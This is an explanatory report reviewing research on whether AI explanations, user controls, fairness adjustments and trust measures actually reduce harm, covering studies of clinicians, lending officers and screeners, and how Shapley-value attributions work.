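# How well explainability, user control, fairness and trust measures reduce AI harms

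## What do these measures promise, and how can anyone tell whether they work?

Explainability, user control, fairness and trust measures are four families of mitigations, which are measures meant to make the harms caused by artificial intelligence (AI) systems rarer or less severe. Harm here means, as *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) defines it, a setback to the interests of a person or group that results from the design, deployment or use of an AI system. Examples include a missed tumour and a benefit payment that stops for no good reason. Laws, company policies and ethics guidelines call for all four families, often on the assumption that they work.

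Explainability measures give people information about why a system produced a particular output. For example, software that analyses chest X-rays may show a radiologist a heatmap alongside its finding, with colour marking the areas of the image that most influenced that finding. Researchers call this a feature attribution because it attributes the output to parts of the input. The heatmap is meant to prevent misdiagnoses caused by overreliance, which here means accepting the software's finding when it is wrong.

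User control means a setting, button or choice that lets a person change what an AI system does to or for them. One example is the "Not Interested" button on a video, which sends feedback to a recommender system, the software that selects and orders what each user sees. Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan note in *PILOT* (2025) that such feeds infer preferences from behaviour and give people little direct say. The button is meant to reduce the harm of a feed that keeps showing people material they find upsetting or simply do not want. Activists, regulators and the platforms themselves have also promoted user control as a response to social media addiction, misinformation and unequal treatment, according to *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* (2022).

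Fairness measures correct a system that treats groups differently. For example, a welfare office might use a model that scores claimants for possible fraud and wrongly flags immigrants more often than other people. The harm is an investigation, and perhaps lost income, for people who did nothing wrong. Engineers adjust the model until its false positive rate, the share of honest claimants it flags, is more similar across groups.

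Trust measures help people judge how far to rely on a system or its output. They are meant to reduce deception, and a common example is a label on an AI-made video. The goal is calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the system's reliability, so a good measure would lower people's trust in an unreliable system.

### From the offer to the harm

A measure reduces harm only if someone offers it, people notice and use it, and their behaviour or the system's output then changes in a way that lowers the harm. Radiologists may ignore the heatmaps a hospital installs, or study them closely and still sign off on wrong verdicts. Claimants don't need to do anything under the corrected welfare model, but officials have to run it and act on its scores. A video label fails if viewers scroll past it, or if they read and believe it but share the video as genuine anyway.

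An invented example shows how much a weak link can cost. A platform has 1,000 users, each of whom meets 100 unwanted videos a month. It adds a control that removes 80% of them, and 20 people, or 2%, use it. Those 20 would have met 2,000 unwanted videos; the control spares them 1,600. But the whole platform had been serving 100,000, so the overall reduction is 1.6%:

0.02 × 0.80 = 0.016

The platform can truthfully advertise the 80%. If its engineers perfected the control so that it removed everything, the overall figure would rise only to 2%. Persuading a tenth of users to switch on the imperfect version would raise it to 8%.

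This arithmetic assumes that the people who use the control resemble everyone else, which may not be true. If the 20 had the worst feeds on the platform, with 1,000 unwanted videos each, the same control would remove 16,000 out of 118,000, or nearly 14%. Low use is therefore a bad sign but not conclusive, and an evaluator also needs to know who uses the control. Unwanted videos are a nuisance to most people but dangerous to a few, and even then the number removed doesn't show whether those few are better off.

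*From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) recommends writing down such a causal path for every harm that a rule addresses, along with the points where an intervention could act and the evidence that would distinguish between competing explanations. Without this, rules may target a visible correlate of the harm instead of its cause. Much current guidance falls well short of this standard. Researchers for the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) extracted 831 mitigations from 13 documents, including safety reports, risk frameworks and a draft code of practice, and found that many did not specify which type of risk they were supposed to address. Testing and auditing was the most common kind, with 127 entries. The researchers caution that these counts do not measure how important a mitigation is or how widely organisations have adopted it.

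### Why satisfaction, trust and compliance are weak evidence

Harm is slow and expensive to measure, so evaluators often use easier measures, and user satisfaction is the easiest to collect. In the two studies behind *The Illusion of Control*, people used an experimental social media feed with settings whose effects were hard to verify. When the feed failed to match their expectations, they often blamed themselves. They felt more satisfied when controls were present, whether or not the controls worked, so a satisfaction survey could not have distinguished working controls from dummy ones. Monge Roffarello and De Luca (2026), in *Am I in Control?*, found a milder version of this problem when they compared changes to the design of the TikTok feed. Participants most favoured a version that broke the scroll into pages, although its measured effects were subtler than those of the alternative.

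Measures of stated trust have better evidence behind them. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes a three-question trust scale on which people's scores changed when researchers made a system more or less trustworthy. The scores also predicted whether people intended to rely on the system. But the review concludes that a high or low score alone cannot establish good judgment. That depends on whether trust follows the evidence about the system's performance and whether the person's action suits the risk.

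Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* that choosing a design by how much people trust it can let more AI errors through. Sixty-five participants judged from photographs whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients on a plate, with advice from a simulated AI that was wrong a quarter of the time. They saw two kinds of explanation in turn: a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised, and four pictures of plates it had classed as similar. Participants trusted the AI more with the ingredient lists (3.68 against 3.44 on a five-point scale), but when it was wrong, they reached the right answer 48% of the time with the lists and 63% with the pictures. The sample was small and the stakes were low, though a repeat of the experiment gave the same main results.

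A separate experiment by the same team showed another way that evaluations can mislead. People preferred the pictures when they had to predict what the AI would decide, as many evaluations of explanations require, but preferred the lists when they had to make the decision themselves.

Legal compliance is a different sort of proxy for reduced harm because it concerns the organisation rather than the user. A law can make a platform offer a button, but the platform can comply fully even if nobody presses it. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI systems for a living. In the few studies that looked at regulated fields such as finance, hiring and healthcare, organisations often formally required fairness testing but rarely gave it systematic support or staff with the right expertise. Practitioners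 elsewhere worried that their documentation was becoming a compliance exercise. Regulation can still help, since practitioners in Europe often traced their awareness of these issues to it, but several more steps are needed before awareness reduces harm.

### What researchers usually measure

*Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected from 257 papers 791 measures that computing researchers use to check whether an AI system lives up to ethical principles. About 90% concerned four principles that cover most of this report's subject: fairness (46.4%), transparency (21.1%), privacy (14.2%) and trust (10.6%). More of the measures assessed the model (57%) or its outputs (43%) than what happens between the output and the user (25%). A measure could count under more than one heading.

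Rismani and colleagues borrow a distinction between hazards and harms from safety engineering. A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, such as a model that produces offensive text, and the harm is what a person then experiences. Nearly all the measures they collected assess hazards, and they found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component through to a harm that users experienced. Only 26.9% of the measures came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, and few of those came with a discussion of where to set the threshold. A further 17.3% relied on people's own perceptions, which have the weaknesses already described. The database search ended in August 2023, so the collection includes little about how researchers evaluate the chatbots and agents that have spread since.

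Many of the tools that organisations use to govern AI also lack evidence that they work. Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, examined 226 of these tools, including checklists, documentation templates and software for detecting bias. Only 82 (36.3%) came with any evidence that their makers had checked whether they were usable or effective. That figure overstates how many were shown to be effective, because a hypothetical case study or a test of the code was enough to qualify. Other researchers may have tested some of the tools later, but Kuehnert and colleagues doubt that busy organisations look for such studies, and they warn of a "false sense of assurance". Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, read the published evaluations of 27 tools more closely. Most were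 small studies that tested how easily people could use the tool but not whether using it changed how they built AI.

The most quoted figure for explanations is starker, but it probably overstates the problem. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) counted 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found that 128 of them, or 0.7%, reported a test with people. But they checked only the 253 papers whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "user evaluation", so they missed any paper that described its human study in other words. They also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five involved actual users. The true share may well be closer to that, but most explanation methods would still be untested on the people who are supposed to understand them.

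### How the study designs differ

Berman and colleagues borrow the distinction between efficacy and effectiveness from medicine and education. A measure has efficacy if it can work under ideal conditions, and effectiveness if it makes a difference when people use it in ordinary life. A study has internal validity when its design rules out other causes of the result, and external validity when the result holds for other people and places. Increasing one kind of validity often reduces the other, so laboratory evidence and evidence from deployed systems should be considered separately.

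In a vignette experiment, participants read about an invented situation and report how they would react. Researchers randomly vary one detail. For example, a random half of the participants might learn why a bank's system refused a loan, while the other half do not. Any difference between the two groups' answers must then come from the explanation or from chance, and researchers can calculate how often chance alone would produce a difference that large. However, the experiment only measures how people say they would react to an imaginary refusal, and people who are refused a real loan may act differently.

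Other laboratory experiments come closer by giving people actual decisions to make, as Buçinca and colleagues did. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found 22 studies that objectively measured whether people followed an AI's advice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. Twenty of them used novices, so the results may not apply to radiologists or judges.

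A sock-puppet audit tests a platform with automated accounts instead of real users. Researchers have the accounts watch the same videos, but only some accounts press the button being tested. If the two groups' feeds then differ by more than the feeds of identical accounts normally would, the button has an effect. This method needs no help from the company and tests the live product. It cannot show how many people would press the button, or whether the automated accounts behave enough like people for the platform to treat them the same way.

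A randomised field trial can cover the whole chain. Researchers offer the measure to a randomly chosen group of real users or offices, withhold it from the rest, and follow both groups through ordinary use. Comparing everyone who got the offer with everyone who did not gives the effect of offering the measure, including on people who never use it. In the invented platform above, this effect is the 1.6%. Comparing only those who chose to use the measure with everyone else brings back the problem that the two groups may have differed from the start. Trials are expensive and usually short, so they can miss harms that develop slowly.

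In a live pilot, an organisation tries a measure in its real work for a limited time, often at a single site. Pilots are useful for finding practical failures, such as staff switching off an alert because it goes off all day. But without a comparison group, nobody can separate the effect of the measure from the effect of anything else that changed during the pilot.

Companies can run tests that no outsider could match, because they can randomise millions of accounts and draw on complete logs of what each person saw and did. But the company also chooses which outcome to measure, which may be time spent on the app rather than wellbeing, and decides whether to publish. Favourable results that a company chooses to release therefore deserve more suspicion than results that emerge through a court or a leak, though leaked documents can be partial too.

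Regulators can use their legal power to demand the model, the data and the records of decisions about real people, so their audits can establish what a system did to whom. But an audit generally shows the system at only one point in time. To learn whether a correction reduced the harm, the regulator has to measure again later, ideally comparing the result with a similar office that made no change.

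Meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate, giving more weight to the more precise ones. It inherits the studies' flaws, and if researchers tend to leave disappointing results unpublished, the pooled figure will overstate the benefit. An average near zero can also hide benefits and harms that cancel out. Raees and Papangelis did not pool the 22 studies they reviewed, but among those that tested ways to improve reliance, seven reported a benefit, five a worsening and six no clear effect.

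Pooling requires a common unit, since one study may count errors while another uses a seven-point questionnaire. The usual answer is the standardised mean difference, which the HTA Glossary's *standardised mean difference (SMD)* entry defines as the difference between two means divided by an estimate of the standard deviation, or typical spread of scores, within the groups:

d = (mean of group A − mean of group B) / standard deviation

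If people with a new control meet an average of 6 unwanted videos a day, people without it meet 8, and the standard deviation is 4, then d, the difference divided by the standard deviation, is −0.5. A drop from 4.0 to 3.5 on a questionnaire with a standard deviation of 1 also gives −0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 69% of the people with the control then fall below the average for those without it. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but these labels describe only statistical size, and a small difference in deaths matters more than a large one in annoyance.

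*'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* (2020), a trial of ways to curb Facebook use, shows why an effect size needs a comparison group. One group had the newsfeed removed, another got reminders of its goals, and a third got neither. For each group, the researchers divided the average fall in overuse score by the spread of the changes within the group, which gives a close relative of the standardised mean difference. The result was 0.53 for removing the feed and 0.45 for the reminders. Both would look respectable on their own, but the result for the group that got neither was 0.54. The researchers suggest that taking part in the study may have been enough to make people reflect on their habits.

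## Do explanations help people catch an AI system's mistakes?

Explanations add little, on average, to the accuracy of people who already have an AI system's answer. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026; XAI means explainable AI) pooled 33 studies in which people chose between fixed options, with or without AI help. People who received the AI's answer and an explanation did better than people who received no help, with a standardised mean difference of 0.52, but their advantage over people who received only the answer was 0.09. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.09 means that the average person given an explanation scored higher than about 54% of those given only the answer, compared with 50% if explanations had no effect.

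Only the comparison with AI answers given without explanations tests the explanations themselves. People who go from no help to an explained answer receive both a prediction and an explanation. If the AI is more accurate than they are, they can raise their scores by copying its answer and ignoring the explanation. A supplier of explanation software could truthfully quote the 0.52 in its advertising, even though most of the improvement would come from the predictions.

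Even the 0.09 is probably too high. Haag used a standard checklist to rate each study's risk of bias from problems such as unclear random assignment and selective reporting. Explanations improved on AI alone by 0.28 in the studies at high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.05 in those at low risk. Chance could easily produce a difference of 0.05 (p = 0.38). The 95% confidence interval for the low-risk studies runs from −0.04 to 0.14, so explanations may still help a little, but a large average benefit is unlikely.

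The type of explanation made no clear difference either. The effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples of similar cases, and −0.02 for counterfactual explanations, which state a change in the inputs that would have produced a different output. Given the margins of error, these differences are too small to rank the three types. Five unusual results accounted for most of the disagreement between studies. When Haag removed them, the share of the variation that sampling error could not explain fell from 50% to 15%, and the average stayed at about 0.10. The small average therefore doesn't seem to result from large benefits in many studies offsetting large harms in many others. Benefits and harms could still offset each other within a single study, because Haag measured only accuracy.

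People's final answers can become more accurate even as they accept more of an AI's mistakes. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Without explanations, people accept 72 of the 80 right answers and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. Rejecting a wrong answer leaves them with the right one, so they finish with 82 correct answers (72 accepted + 10 rejected). With explanations, they accept 76 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones, and finish with 84 correct answers (76 accepted + 8 rejected). Their accuracy rises by two percentage points, but they also accept two more of the AI's mistakes. Whether that is an improvement overall depends on how much harm the mistakes do.

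### When the AI is wrong

Explanations are supposed to make AI safer because people who can see an AI's reasoning will notice when it is bad. The US Food and Drug Administration, which oversees AI-powered medical software, has asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a direct test of this idea, described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. They gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants vignettes with chest X-rays from real patients whose breathing was failing. The clinicians had to judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition.

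Without help, participants were right about 73% of the time. Ratings from a reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the same ratings with heatmaps raised it by 4.4 points. The researchers also showed them models deliberately trained to be biased, including one that rated pneumonia as highly likely in any patient aged 80 or over. The biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and adding heatmaps did not reverse this drop. The heatmaps should have been a strong clue to the bias, because they highlighted features outside the lungs, such as the low bone density that comes with age.

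A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a model's output, but the clinician has to work out why. Someone who sees colour over the bones has to realise that the model is estimating the patient's age, that age is a poor reason to diagnose pneumonia, and that the rating is therefore worthless. The heatmaps in this experiment highlighted what the model was using, and clinicians still made mistakes, so more faithful explanations would not have been enough.

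The vignettes limit what the experiment can show about hospitals. Clinicians on a ward can examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague, and any of these might expose a bad rating. They are also busier than study participants and may look at a heatmap less carefully. The bias in the experiment was also unusually crude. Products on sale are more likely to have subtler faults, which would probably be harder to spot in a heatmap.

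Other research on medical images gives little reason to think that the result was a fluke. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations (*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 2026). Of the 33 studies that measured understanding, 25 found that explanations improved it, as did 24 of the 33 that measured trust. But only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations made clinicians safer, for example by including cases that the AI had got wrong. Two found an improvement, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. The evidence is also weak, because the median study involved ten clinicians and the reviewers rated about 60% of the studies as being at high risk of bias.

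One of the stronger studies in the review measured the effect of an AI's predictions separately from that of its explanations. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with the AI's prediction, and then with a heatmap added as an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heatmap, but the second gain was not statistically significant. When surgeons changed a decision after seeing the heatmap, the change was wrong 31% of the time.

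The largest experiment that Ud Din and colleagues identified is not among their 51 because researchers had drawn the explanations by hand. Ninety-two radiologists made 2,760 decisions, and heatmaps, with or without numerical details, did not reduce their overreliance on incorrect suggestions. A separate eye-tracking experiment suggests one reason. Physicians looked at explanations no more closely when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe. Explanations cannot alert people to bad advice if people study them only after becoming suspicious.

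### When people bother to check

Checking an AI's answer takes effort, and people may reasonably decide that it isn't worth it. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) use this idea to explain overreliance. A person can accept the answer, ignore it and do the task alone, or check it, perhaps with an explanation. Accepting takes almost no effort but risks an error. An explanation makes checking more attractive only if checking with it takes much less work than doing the task from scratch.

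By this standard, the explanations in many earlier experiments could hardly have helped. In a reading comprehension test, working through the AI's explanation may take as much effort as reading the passage. Someone estimating the calories in a photographed meal gains little from a list of its ingredients, because they still have to estimate the calories in each one and add them up. If an explanation saves no work, people who would have accepted the AI's answer without an explanation will probably still accept it.

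Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five studies with 731 participants, who worked with a simulated AI to find the exit of a maze. Mazes suit this test because checking whether a proposed route hits a wall is quicker than solving a large maze. On easy mazes, people who saw an explanation accepted wrong answers as often as those who saw only the AI's answer. On harder mazes, people who saw an explanation accepted wrong answers less often.

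Two further studies varied how hard the explanation was to understand, and overreliance fell more when it was easier to follow. In the fourth study, a larger payment for correct answers also reduced overreliance. The last study estimated how much money explanations were worth to people, and the value was higher when the explanation was easy to understand or the maze was difficult.

These results are good evidence that explanations can work, and they account for many of the failures without assuming that people are gullible. However, anyone can confirm that a route leads out of a maze, and most important decisions can't be confirmed so easily. Explanations helped more in harder mazes because the task became harder while the explanation stayed fairly easy to check. By contrast, judging the argument for a hard diagnosis may require the same knowledge as making the diagnosis. The cost-benefit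 account implies that the advantage of explanations will shrink when a harder decision also makes the explanation harder to check.

People may also skip an explanation when they are paid for something other than catching the AI's mistakes. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which participants acted as lending officers and reviewed real requests for $10,000 loans. They could find out why an AI had flagged one borrower as riskier than another, and the explanation might have revealed that race or gender had influenced the rating. They often chose not to look, and were most likely to skip the explanation when their bonuses depended on whether borrowers repaid.

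Payment made people more careful in the mazes because it rewarded catching the AI's mistakes. A bonus for repaid loans gives a lending officer no reason to catch discrimination, and may give them a reason to avoid learning about it. Explanations may therefore do little to prevent discrimination unless banks also change what they reward.

### When an explanation sounds convincing

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, can write a fluent justification for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects decisions by 257 medical students in their fourth to sixth years at a Chinese teaching hospital. The students chose one of five drugs for each of 15 written cases from a bank of exam questions. The advice came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was right on 73.4% of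 the questions in the bank. The students had averaged 61.7% on a short test of similar questions.

For each case, a student first divided 100 points among the five drugs according to how likely each seemed to be correct. The student then saw the AI's recommendation and divided the points again. About half the students, chosen at random, also saw a written explanation of the recommendation. All the students earned more money for placing points on the correct drug, and the researchers measured accuracy as the share of points on that drug.

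When the AI was right, explanations raised final accuracy from 87.4% to 93.7%, a gain of 6.3 points. When it was wrong, they lowered accuracy from 14.3% to 9.4%, a loss of 4.9 points. Because the AI was right about 73% of the time, the average effect was still positive:

0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 = 3.3 points

These explanations would have looked successful in an evaluation that reported only average accuracy. If the gain when the AI was right and the loss when it was wrong did not change, explanations would raise average accuracy for any AI that was right more than about 44% of the time, as most systems are. This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, but a hospital would consider some worse than others.

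Who gained and who lost depended on what the students had thought before they saw the advice:

| Student's first choice | AI's advice | Final accuracy without explanation | Final accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Students who had started with the wrong drug gained about 14 points when the AI explained good advice, while those who had started with the right drug lost about 14 points when it explained bad advice. The loss matters most for safety because these students already knew enough to catch the mistake. Bad advice without an explanation had already led many of them to abandon the correct answer, and adding an explanation led even more to do so.

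Khanna and colleagues also compared students by ability and confidence. Overconfident students with weaker knowledge gained the most from explanations, a net 9.9 points. Able students who were appropriately unsure of themselves gained 3.6 points when the AI was right but lost 12.4 when it was wrong. This comparison was exploratory, so the exact figures need confirmation, but the pattern is a concern for anyone who relies on competent, cautious staff to supervise an AI.

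When the AI was wrong, most students also answered wrongly, even if they were told how unsure it was. Some students saw a single recommendation, while others saw the AI's top two choices with percentages, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another. When the AI was wrong and gave no explanation, accuracy was 18.2% with percentages and 10.4% with a single recommendation. Explanations lowered these figures to 11.6% and 7.3%. Khanna and colleagues conclude that percentages made explanations more harmful, but the difference between the two drops is small compared with its margin of error. Students who saw both percentages and explanations also did slightly better than those who saw only a single recommendation. A safer reading is that explanations undid most of the benefit of the percentages.

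SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and two colleagues in which people caught 16.2% of an AI's errors when it gave a written explanation and 37.5% when it gave only a confidence figure. In the first version of their paper, the researchers warned of a "Persuasion Paradox". But in a revised version, they reported that the differences between the four kinds of support they had compared were not statistically significant (p = .055), and they concluded that no single kind works everywhere.

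More experienced people may be harder to mislead. Zewe (2026), in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, describes a study in *Nature Medicine* that tested lay people and primary care clinicians on images of skin disease. Lay people trusted an LLM's explanations whether the explanations were right or wrong, and found vague or generic ones more convincing. Their accuracy improved overall, but largely because they deferred to the AI. Incorrect AI advice did not mislead the clinicians, who did best when they saw a prediction with no explanation.

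The hospital clinicians in Jabbour's experiment also had professional training, but they did not show that resistance, and their performance fell. The tasks and the models' errors differed, so expertise may protect people from some kinds of bad advice and not others. In both experiments, explanations failed to give clinicians the protection that regulators hope for.

### When there is no answer key

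Many organisations want AI to help with judgments that can't be marked right or wrong at the time. MIT Solve, a programme that funds social ventures, had to decide which entries to a 2024 competition on health equity deserved a closer look. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) describes a field experiment, run with MIT Solve's directors, in which 72 experts and 156 other volunteers from the community screened 48 real entries. The researchers randomly assigned each person to two of three conditions: no AI, pass-or-fail recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4, and the same recommendations with a written rationale.

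Both kinds of AI help made screeners 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry than when they worked alone. The rationales made no significant difference when the recommendation rested on objective criteria, but on subjective criteria, screeners followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when it gave a rationale. Experts and non-experts responded similarly.

This fits the cost-benefit account. A screener can check a factual objection against the entry itself, but a claim that an idea lacks promise gives them little to check, so they may judge it by how well it reads. Mouse-movement data also fit this account. Screeners who engaged more with the AI's objective reasons for failing an entry were more likely to overrule it, especially when they were shown a rationale. But people who already doubt a recommendation may also engage more with the reasons for it, so the engagement may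 not have caused the overruling.

In a later paper from the same experiment, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) examined whether the extra agreement led to better choices. Across 3,002 decisions, rationales increased compliance but did not improve decision quality compared with recommendations alone. The researchers also saw signs that rationales might lead people to reject unconventional ideas with high potential.

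Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports a stronger conclusion from a newer version of the research. Screeners who saw rationales were especially likely to follow the AI's recommendations to reject an entry, including wrong ones, so they turned down substantially more good ideas. They also overruled the AI less often when they would have been right to.

The study counted an idea as "good" if an independent panel of experts would have advanced it. The panel might have been wrong, and the study did not establish which ventures would have succeeded. The two versions of the study also differ on how much the AI helped. In the 2025 conference paper, screeners with either kind of AI assistance did better than those working alone, but in the newer version, only recommendations without rationales helped. In both versions, adding a rationale did not improve quality.

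### Can better designs help?

Some researchers think explanations fail mainly because systems present them badly. One remedy is to make people think before they can rely on the AI, for instance by asking for their own answer first or making them wait for the explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which such measures reduced overreliance but also made people less willing to accept correct advice, which cancelled much of the benefit. Participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, which may discourage companies from offering them.

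Deciding before seeing an AI's advice doesn't guarantee that people will catch its mistakes. The medical students all committed to an answer first, and explanations still led many of them to abandon correct choices. Because every student answered first, the experiment can't show whether doing so helped.

Another approach is to give people something to compare, so that they have to weigh the evidence themselves. Ud Din and colleagues found six safety tests, and the only two that showed clear improvements used this approach. In one, ten clinicians saw evidence both for and against a diagnosis, and they became more accurate and better at judging when to trust the AI. In the other, 16 clinicians saw similar past cases instead of a heatmap, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Both studies were small, and Haag's pooled result for examples, 0.07, suggests that showing similar cases is not enough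 by itself.

Partial explanations leave something out, either to save people effort or to make them complete the reasoning. The evidence for them is mostly indirect. In a breast imaging study that Ud Din and colleagues rated among the more reliable, 28 clinicians became less accurate as the explanations became more detailed. This supports showing less, but it doesn't establish that people fill in the missing reasoning.

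An AI system could also explain only the answers it is unusually confident about. Khanna and colleagues estimated from their data that this would achieve 70% of the best possible benefit, compared with 52% if the AI always explained itself. They did not test the policy on people. It would work only if the AI's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy, because the AI would still give persuasive explanations for mistakes it was confident about.

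The most promising idea may be to tell people afterwards whether the AI was right. Without this feedback, they can't learn which kinds of case it handles badly or which explanations tend to accompany its mistakes. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis and found that participants typically attended a single session, had no practice and never found out the correct answers. Only ten of the studies included any conditions with such feedback.

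Berger and colleagues compared each human-AI pair with whichever of the two did better alone. With explanations but no feedback, the pairs did worse than the better partner by 0.31 on a standardised scale. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, though the 95% credible interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. Feedback made no clear difference in studies without explanations. This suggests that explanations become useful once people can learn how much to rely on them.

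However, this comparison is between different studies, none of which randomly gave feedback to some participants and not others. Only 24 of the results came from conditions with both feedback and explanations, against 148 with explanations alone. The experiments with feedback may have differed in other ways that made the pairs more successful, although the pattern held when Berger and colleagues controlled for a dozen other features one at a time.

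Feedback is also much easier to give in a laboratory than at work. A participant can learn the right answer within seconds, while a radiologist may wait months to learn that a scan showed an early tumour, or never find out. A bank that refuses a loan doesn't find out whether the applicant would have repaid it. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that delayed or unreliable feedback makes learning harder. Workplaces could have staff practise on past cases with known outcomes, but that would be training as much as explanation.

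### What has happened in real workplaces?

Evidence from everyday use is scarce and comes mainly from hospitals. Of the 51 imaging studies in the review by Ud Din and colleagues, four tested explanations during real or nearly real patient care. In the one that the reviewers describe as a real-time deployment, 45 emergency physicians received an AI's predictions and heatmaps while reading chest X-rays for COVID-19. The model was highly accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses, so the explanations neither misled them nor prevented errors.

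In a second deployment, across three medical centres, diagnosis improved significantly. In a third, 46 clinicians at six hospitals found explanations of ultrasound images useful in roughly three-quarters of cases. Neither result shows that explanations help people catch mistakes. The improvement in diagnosis may have come from the AI's predictions, as it mostly did for the neurosurgeons, and clinicians can find an explanation useful without making better decisions.

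Evidence for banks and offices is weaker still. Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, reported that explanations did not help people detect fraud or match academic papers with suitable reviewers. Chan's lending experiment used real loan requests, but the participants only played the role of lending officers. The MIT Solve study, which used real entries and many experienced screeners, comes closest to ordinary office work. It found that screeners complied more but did not make better decisions.

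Ud Din and colleagues found no randomised controlled trial of explanations in clinical practice, though such trials are routine for drugs. None of the 51 studies followed clinicians long enough to see whether they learned an AI's weaknesses or stopped looking at its explanations, and none measured whether patients were better off.

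## Do explanations describe what the system actually did?

An explanation can be clear and convincing but wrong about the system. Researchers call an explanation faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the output. Faithfulness alone does not improve people's decisions, as the clinicians with heatmaps showed. But an unfaithful explanation can lead a developer to look for the wrong fault, or reassure an auditor when something is badly wrong.

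Some models are simple enough to serve as their own explanation. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants by adding three points for each missed payment and one point for every $5,000 of debt. Anyone can read that rule and work out a score by hand. The rule is the model, so there is no separate explanation that could misdescribe it. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) shows the same thing with algebra. If a model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, then measuring how strongly the output responds to each input gives the weights, w₁ and w₂. The bank's rule may still predict repayment poorly, and a rule with thousands of terms would be too long to follow in practice.

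Organisations often choose more complex models because they can be more accurate. Nobody can read a neural network's millions of learned values and see what rule it follows, so engineers run separate software afterwards to explain its outputs. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced the widely used attribution method SHAP, treats any such explanation as a model itself. This second model can differ from the first, so the explanation may not describe what the system actually did.

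### How Shapley values divide up a prediction

SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. Imagine the members joining one at a time, and record how much the total rises as each arrives. The amount depends on who is already there, so the method averages it over every possible order. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe how this carries over to AI. The features, such as income and debt, are the team, and the prediction is what they earn:

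credit for a feature = average, over all orders, of (prediction once the feature joins − prediction just before)

Suppose a model puts an applicant's risk of default at 0.2 when it has neither feature, 0.5 with income alone, 0.4 with debt alone and 0.8 with both. Two features can join in two orders:

| Order | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 |
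| Debt first | 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 | 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.25 |

Income alone would add 0.3 and debt alone 0.2, but together they raise the output by 0.6, from 0.2 to 0.8. The method splits the extra 0.1 evenly, so it credits income with 0.35 and debt with 0.25, which add up to the full rise. Ten features can be added in 3,628,800 different orders, so software usually estimates the average across orders.

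It is harder to define "without debt", because most models can't run with a blank. The software has to fill the gap with other people's values. If it draws them from all applicants, it may invent someone with an income of $15,000 and a mortgage of $900,000. The training data included no such person, but the model's output for them still affects the explanation. Developers can exploit this weakness to make a discriminatory model look fair. If the software instead draws only from people who resemble the applicant, the combinations are realistic, but it can credit a feature that the model doesn't use, simply because that feature is correlated with one it does.

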